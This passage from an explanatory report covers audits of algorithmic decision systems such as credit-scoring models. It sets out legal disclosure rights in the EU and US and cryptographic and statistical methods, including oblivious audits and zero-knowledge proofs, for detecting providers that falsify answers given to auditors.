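Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system in a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help people whose bank has an employee confirm the software's recommendation. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

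The Act gives the authorities that supervise high-risk systems access to the systems' documentation and to their training and testing data. The authorities can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Providers cannot withhold trade secrets from the authorities, who must keep those secrets confidential.

The Act originally set these provisions to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the core rules for high-risk systems of this kind to as late as 2 December 2027. An auditor planning work in December 2026 should not count on the explanations or the authorities' access to code.

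### Reasons and price notices in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require them to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. But the rule's official commentary states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that lenders need not explain how a factor counted against them.

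If the lender used a credit score from an outside company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of enquiries. Neither law requires the lender to reveal its formula, so it seldom needs to claim a trade secret to keep the formula private. A list of four reasons could be accurate without revealing whether the system uses 20 features or 2,000.

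New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge from retailers. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Exceptions include some financial companies and some subscription discounts.

Customers do not learn from the notice which data the business used or whether they are paying more than others, so the business does not need to claim trade secrecy to withhold those details. The requirement might not cover experiments like Instacart's if, as the company said, it assigned prices at random without using personal data. Still, the notice gives an auditor the business's admission that some personal data affects the price, which the Instacart volunteers could not establish from screenshots.

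### Which claims the laws help to establish

| Legal duty | Who receives what | Status in December 2026 | Claims it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected: their data and how the provider used it | In force | At least once; cause of one decision |
| German section 37a | The person scored: data, criteria, main weights and recipients | In force since 20 November 2026 | At least once; cause of a score |
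| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Everyone: a recommender's main parameters | In force | Possible causes to test |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40, public data | Eligible researchers: publicly accessible data | In force | At least once; how often, among public posts |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40, internal data | Approved researchers: data for studying systemic risks | In force; procedure since 29 October 2025 | How often; cause, if the data includes experiments |
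| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected: the system's role and the decision's main elements | Original date August 2026; Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 | Cause of one decision |
| AI Act, authorities' access | Supervisors: documents, data and sometimes source code | As above, for the high-risk rules | All four, but "never" only if the system is simple enough to analyse |
| US credit laws | The refused applicant: main reasons, and the score if the lender used one | In force | At least once; possible cause of one refusal |
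| New York pricing law | The customer: a notice that personal data affected the price | In force since 10 November 2025 | At least once, for the use of personal data |

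## Checking whether answers and disclosures are true

Most black-box methods assume that the auditor gets the same answers as real users. For example, an incoherent pair can expose a false explanation only if both decisions are genuine. If the lender gave auditors different answers than it gave applicants, more queries would only make a wrong estimate look more precise.

A few false answers can change an audit's verdict when the true gap is near the legal limit. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta had searched its public Ad Library for the terms Japanese users were entering to find scam adverts, and had deleted adverts that looked fraudulent (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). According to the report, this made the results regulators saw look cleaner. Meta denies that this was misleading.

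In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, an auditor who saw only decisions could not tell false answers from honest ones. The auditor therefore needs something to compare the answers with.

### Checks with known answers

Suppose 20 recent applicants have shown the auditor the lender's decisions on their applications. The auditor mixes these applications into an audit of 400 cases. If the lender's answer for any of the 20 differs from the original decision, the auditor has reason to doubt the other 380 answers.

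In their August 2026 paper on oblivious audits, Godinot and colleagues give the chance of detecting altered answers this way as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where n is the number of cases in the audit, m the number of altered answers, k the number of cases with known answers, and q the chance that the provider cannot recognise a known case as a check. The table applies the formula to an audit of 200 renters and 200 other people, with 20 known answers.

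| Altered answers | Largest possible change in the group gap | Chance of detection, q = 1 | Chance of detection, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 5 points | 40% | 22% |
| 40 | 20 points | 88% | 64% |

Checking against known answers is good at exposing a large distortion but often misses a small one, which may be enough to hide a gap just over the limit. If two of the 400 answers were altered, the auditor would need to know the right answers to 311 cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The auditor could then estimate the gap from those 311 cases alone.

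The known answers should come from the system itself. Godinot and colleagues also suggest asking outsiders to label the cases, but a system's genuine answers can still be wrong. In their experiments, models trained on the COMPAS data were right only about two-thirds of the time, so about a third of their genuine answers would have looked false. An answer may also change because the provider has updated its model, so the auditor should collect the known answers shortly before the audit.

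A provider is less likely to recognise an audit that uses real cases, but a single auditor seldom has enough of them. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations such as hospitals and employers audit a language model together. Each submits its own private cases to the model and shares only four numbers: how many people from each group it submitted, and how many in each group got a positive decision. The researchers assume, but do not test, that the provider answers these queries as it would answer anyone else's.

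Auditors who pool their results also have to check one another. In one test with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make a gap of 23 percentage points look acceptable. Biswas and colleagues propose running the audit in rounds, limiting how much each auditor can contribute to a round, and comparing each auditor's new counts with its earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same collection of cases, so its counts should stay consistent. The method gives less weight to inconsistent counts.

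In tests on two datasets, models with large or moderate gaps never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were the hardest to judge. The tests assumed that dishonest auditors did not coordinate.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider answer many more cases than the auditor will read, without learning which ones the auditor reads. Their oblivious audit has four steps:

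1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases. Either can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The provider runs its system on every candidate and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short fingerprint of the stored answers, which the auditor can use to check that the provider does not change them later.
3. The auditor picks a smaller audit set at random, adds a few cases with known answers, and retrieves only the answers to these.
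4. The auditor compares the known answers, calculates the group gap and reaches a verdict.

The retrieval in step 3 uses a technique called private information retrieval. Suppose the provider has stored four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and encrypts each number, so the provider cannot see where the 1 is. This type of encryption still allows arithmetic on the hidden numbers. The provider multiplies each one by the matching stored answer and adds up the results:

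0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1

The total is also encrypted, and only the auditor can read it.

This is fast enough to be practical. One retrieval took about a millisecond from a 128 KiB table and 3.6 seconds from an 8 GiB table. At one bit per decision, the lender's answers to all 1,048,576 combinations would fill exactly 128 KiB, so the auditor could read 400 of them in under half a second. These times do not include preparing the table, and the provider also has to run its system on every candidate.

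### How much the hidden audit set helps

A random audit set will usually show about the same gap as the whole candidate set. A dishonest provider that wanted to be confident of passing would therefore have to falsify answers across the whole candidate set, with a margin for sampling error. The paper's theorem uses a margin of

√(2 ln(4/δ) / s)

where s is the size of the smaller group in the audit set and δ is the risk of failing that the provider accepts. With 200 people in the smaller group and a 5% risk, the margin is 21 percentage points.

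The guarantee is weaker than Godinot and colleagues suggest. They say a provider needs the resulting number of false answers, but they prove only that this many are enough, so fewer might do. With a legal limit of five points, the provider also could not leave a margin of 21 points, because a gap cannot shrink below zero.

The paper calculates the effect for seven comparisons between groups, using data on credit card defaults, COMPAS and hate speech on Twitter. It sets the limit at half of each model's gap. The table shows three of the seven results, with 50 known answers.

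| Data and groups | Detection in an ordinary audit | Detection with a hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These percentages come from the formulas, not from trial audits of a dishonest provider. In all seven comparisons, the margin for sampling error was larger than the limit, so the paper assumed that a provider facing a hidden audit set would give enough false answers to remove the whole gap. In the ordinary audit, it assumed that the provider would remove only half the gap. The share of false answers is therefore about twice as high with a hidden audit set, which accounts for the whole improvement in detection. A provider that accepted a 50% chance of failing would be no easier to detect than in an ordinary audit.

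Detection stays below 3% for the hate speech data because the smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidates and the excess gap is under half a percentage point. Godinot and colleagues recommend including more people from small groups in both the candidate set and the audit set.

The protocol also has limits that a better sample would not remove. The digest commits the lender to its stored answers, but only the cases with known answers let the auditor check the stored ones against the decisions that applicants receive. The lender also has to fill in the eight undisclosed features if the auditor describes candidates by the 12 disclosed ones. If the lender proposes past applicants instead, their records contain all 20 features, but the auditor must check that the lender has not picked flattering cases.

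The provider could instead run its model on encrypted cases that it cannot read, so the two sides would not need a shared candidate set. Godinot and colleagues consider this too demanding for now, because it takes far more computing and often requires changes to the model. Their own protocol also needs the provider's cooperation, so they assume that a regulator can impose it, which a researcher with access only to the lender's web page could not do.

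### Comparing answers with the facts

An auditor who has none of the system's past answers may still have a dataset labelled with the facts of each case, such as whether a borrower repaid. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such a dataset helps. The auditor counts how often the provider's answers disagree with the labels. If they disagree more often than a reasonably good model's answers would, the auditor suspects that the provider has altered some of them.

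The auditor must keep the dataset secret. The paper proves that knowledge the provider also has, such as a public dataset, gives the auditor no guarantee against false answers. With a secret dataset, the auditor can calculate in advance the chance of detecting false answers, assuming that every model within the tolerated error rate is equally likely. This chance depends partly on the dataset's labels. If they show a large gap between the groups, answers that show no gap must contradict many of the labels. The calculated chance is zero if the labels show no gap.

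Unintentional errors also make falsified answers harder to spot. Suppose a lending model is wrong 15% of the time even when none of its answers are falsified. In 400 cases, the auditor would expect about 60 errors, and chance alone could easily change that number by seven. Two falsified answers would therefore go unnoticed, but a single mismatch with the system's own recent answers would be enough to raise suspicion.

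The researchers tested the idea on models that predicted employment from Minnesota census records, and on others that recognised attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities. Gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points could stay hidden. When the researchers increased the number of cases from 100 to 5,000 in four settings, the gap that could stay hidden fell towards zero only for smiling. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict error limit. In the other three settings, part of the gap could stay hidden even with the largest samples. Predicting who will repay a loan is probably more like these harder tasks.

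### When the provider declares its type of model

A provider might instead declare what type of model it uses, such as a decision tree. In the 2024 paper by Godinot and colleagues, the provider may change its model after the audit, but the new model must be of the declared type and give the same answers the provider has already given. The auditor wants to know how much the group gap could change within those limits.

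If the declared type can fit any data, the gap could be almost anything. A difference between two approval rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. After the audit, the range of possible gaps is still

2 − (s₁ + s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has tested. Testing 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8. To reduce it to 0.1, or ten percentage points, the auditor would have to test 95% of both groups. An auditor who does not know the type of model faces the same problem, because any pattern of answers is then possible.

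Many models are less flexible than this. Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They tried 500 settings on three datasets, and each audit covered 10% of a dataset. They also measured each model's capacity, which is how well it could fit randomly assigned labels. Models with higher capacity had a wider range of gaps that were still possible after the audit.

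On the two larger datasets, the settings that worked best on new data left a range close to zero, so an honest lender that tunes its model for accuracy may be fairly easy to audit. But in ten of the twelve combinations of model type and dataset, the hardest settings to audit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. A regulator therefore cannot rely on lenders' pursuit of accuracy to keep models easy to audit, and would also have to check that the declaration was true. The paper concludes that regulators need more than black-box access, or should explore certificates that the provider produces and the auditor can check with little effort.

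### What cryptographic proofs certify

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, the lender could publish a digest of its model, committing itself to that model without disclosing the parameters. It could then prove that this model returned "refuse" for a particular application. According to Godinot and colleagues (2026), researchers have also designed proofs that a provider trained a decision tree fairly, and that a system treated groups fairly on the data it received in use. Such proofs typically need the provider's active cooperation and may require a lot of computation.

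*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) notes that research on such proofs has mostly dealt with whether a calculation is correct. It presents a method for statistical claims, such as that a model refuses 30% of applicants. The provider does most of the work, and the auditor checks a small part of it.

In the simplest version, the auditor sends the provider a random sample of cases, and the provider returns an answer for each. The auditor calculates the refusal rate from these answers, then runs the model on a small random subset of the cases to check the answers. If the reported rate is wrong by g, at least a share g of the answers must be false, so each check has at least that chance of finding a false one. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, about 3/g checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. For an error of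 one percentage point, the auditor needs about 300 checks, and the provider has to answer on the order of 1/g², or 10,000, cases.

A more elaborate version lets the provider send less data. The provider reports only the total number of refusals, then splits the sample in half and gives a total for each half. The auditor checks that the two add up, picks one half at random and asks the provider to split it. This continues until only one case is left, which the auditor runs through the model. If the provider reports three refusals among eight cases when there were five, each full run from the total down to a single case has at least a 25% chance of exposing the error, and ten runs have at least a 94% chance.

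The auditor runs the model less, but Couteau and colleagues prove that an auditor generally still has to collect a number of real cases proportional to 1/g². Using artificial cases from a public generator avoids the need to collect real ones. A lottery draw can select these artificial cases after the provider has fixed its model, and many auditors can then share the same set.

But the result applies only to the artificial population, and the error for the real one can again be large for small groups. Suppose the two populations are 0.01 apart, by the same distance measure as in *P2NIA*, and renters make up a tenth of the artificial one. The paper's bound still allows the renters' approval rate to be wrong by up to 22 percentage points.

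Couteau and colleagues also assume that the model stays fixed and that the auditor can run it. Their proof does not cover a provider that changes its model after learning which cases are in the audit. An auditor who could run the model only through the lender's web page would have to trust the answers on that page. Any update also requires a new certificate, so it would be hard to keep certificates current for a system that changes as often as Yandex Music's.

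### Whether the inputs are accurate and complete

Suppose the lender proves that its fixed model returned "refuse" for a file that records a missed payment. The applicant has never missed a payment, but a data supplier has confused them with someone else. The proof is still valid, because it only covers what the model did with the file. The supplier could sign its records digitally, which would show where the entry came from and that nobody had changed it since. Someone would still have to compare the entry with other evidence, such as the applicant's bank statements, to find out whether it was true.

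The proof also does not show that the model alone made the decision. The outside fraud check or the daily loan budget from the earlier examples could still have led to a refusal. Applicants could detect some of these cases by comparing the proof with the lender's letter. If the proof shows an approval but the letter is a refusal, something other than the model must have affected the outcome.

Even if the two agree, another system may have influenced the decision through the inputs. Suppose the lender proves that its model reads exactly 12 features, all of them on the disclosed list. One is a "reliability score" that a separate program computes from account history and card spending. That undisclosed data then affects the decision without appearing in the proof. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every program between the original records and the letter. Someone with access to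 the lender's servers would also have to confirm that no other programs were involved.

### Few assumptions that someone can enforce

Each of these methods relies on some extra fact, such as a known decision, a secret dataset, a declared model type or a fixed model. In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan argue that auditors should rely on few such facts, and only on enforceable ones.

Le Merrer and Tredan describe a trade-off between efficiency and reliance on the provider. An auditor with only black-box access can use the same method on any system, but needs many queries and is easier to mislead. An auditor with access to the model's internals needs fewer queries, but has to tailor the method to one system and depends on what the provider discloses. Le Merrer and Tredan prefer assumptions that are "as dark as possible", meaning close to the black-box end, because they expect these to hold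 up best when platforms change quickly and providers may have reasons to mislead auditors. They also want an external check, such as a legal procedure for getting access to data on the provider's servers, whenever an auditor relies on something the provider discloses.

Their article is an opinion piece and does not measure how many queries each assumption saves or how much it would cost to enforce, but its argument is useful for comparing methods. Verifying a declared model type seems hardly worthwhile when the model has high capacity, because a regulator would have to inspect the provider's systems and the auditor could still do no better than choose queries at random. Known answers from real applicants are more worthwhile because the auditor can collect them without the provider's help, although 20 of them will usually miss a small distortion.

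The oblivious audit falls between the two. Cryptography prevents the provider from changing its stored answers, but a regulator still has to make the provider take part. A regulator with access to the provider's servers could also compare the stored answers with the log of decisions already sent to applicants, which would test whether they match much more thoroughly than checking 20 or 50 known answers.
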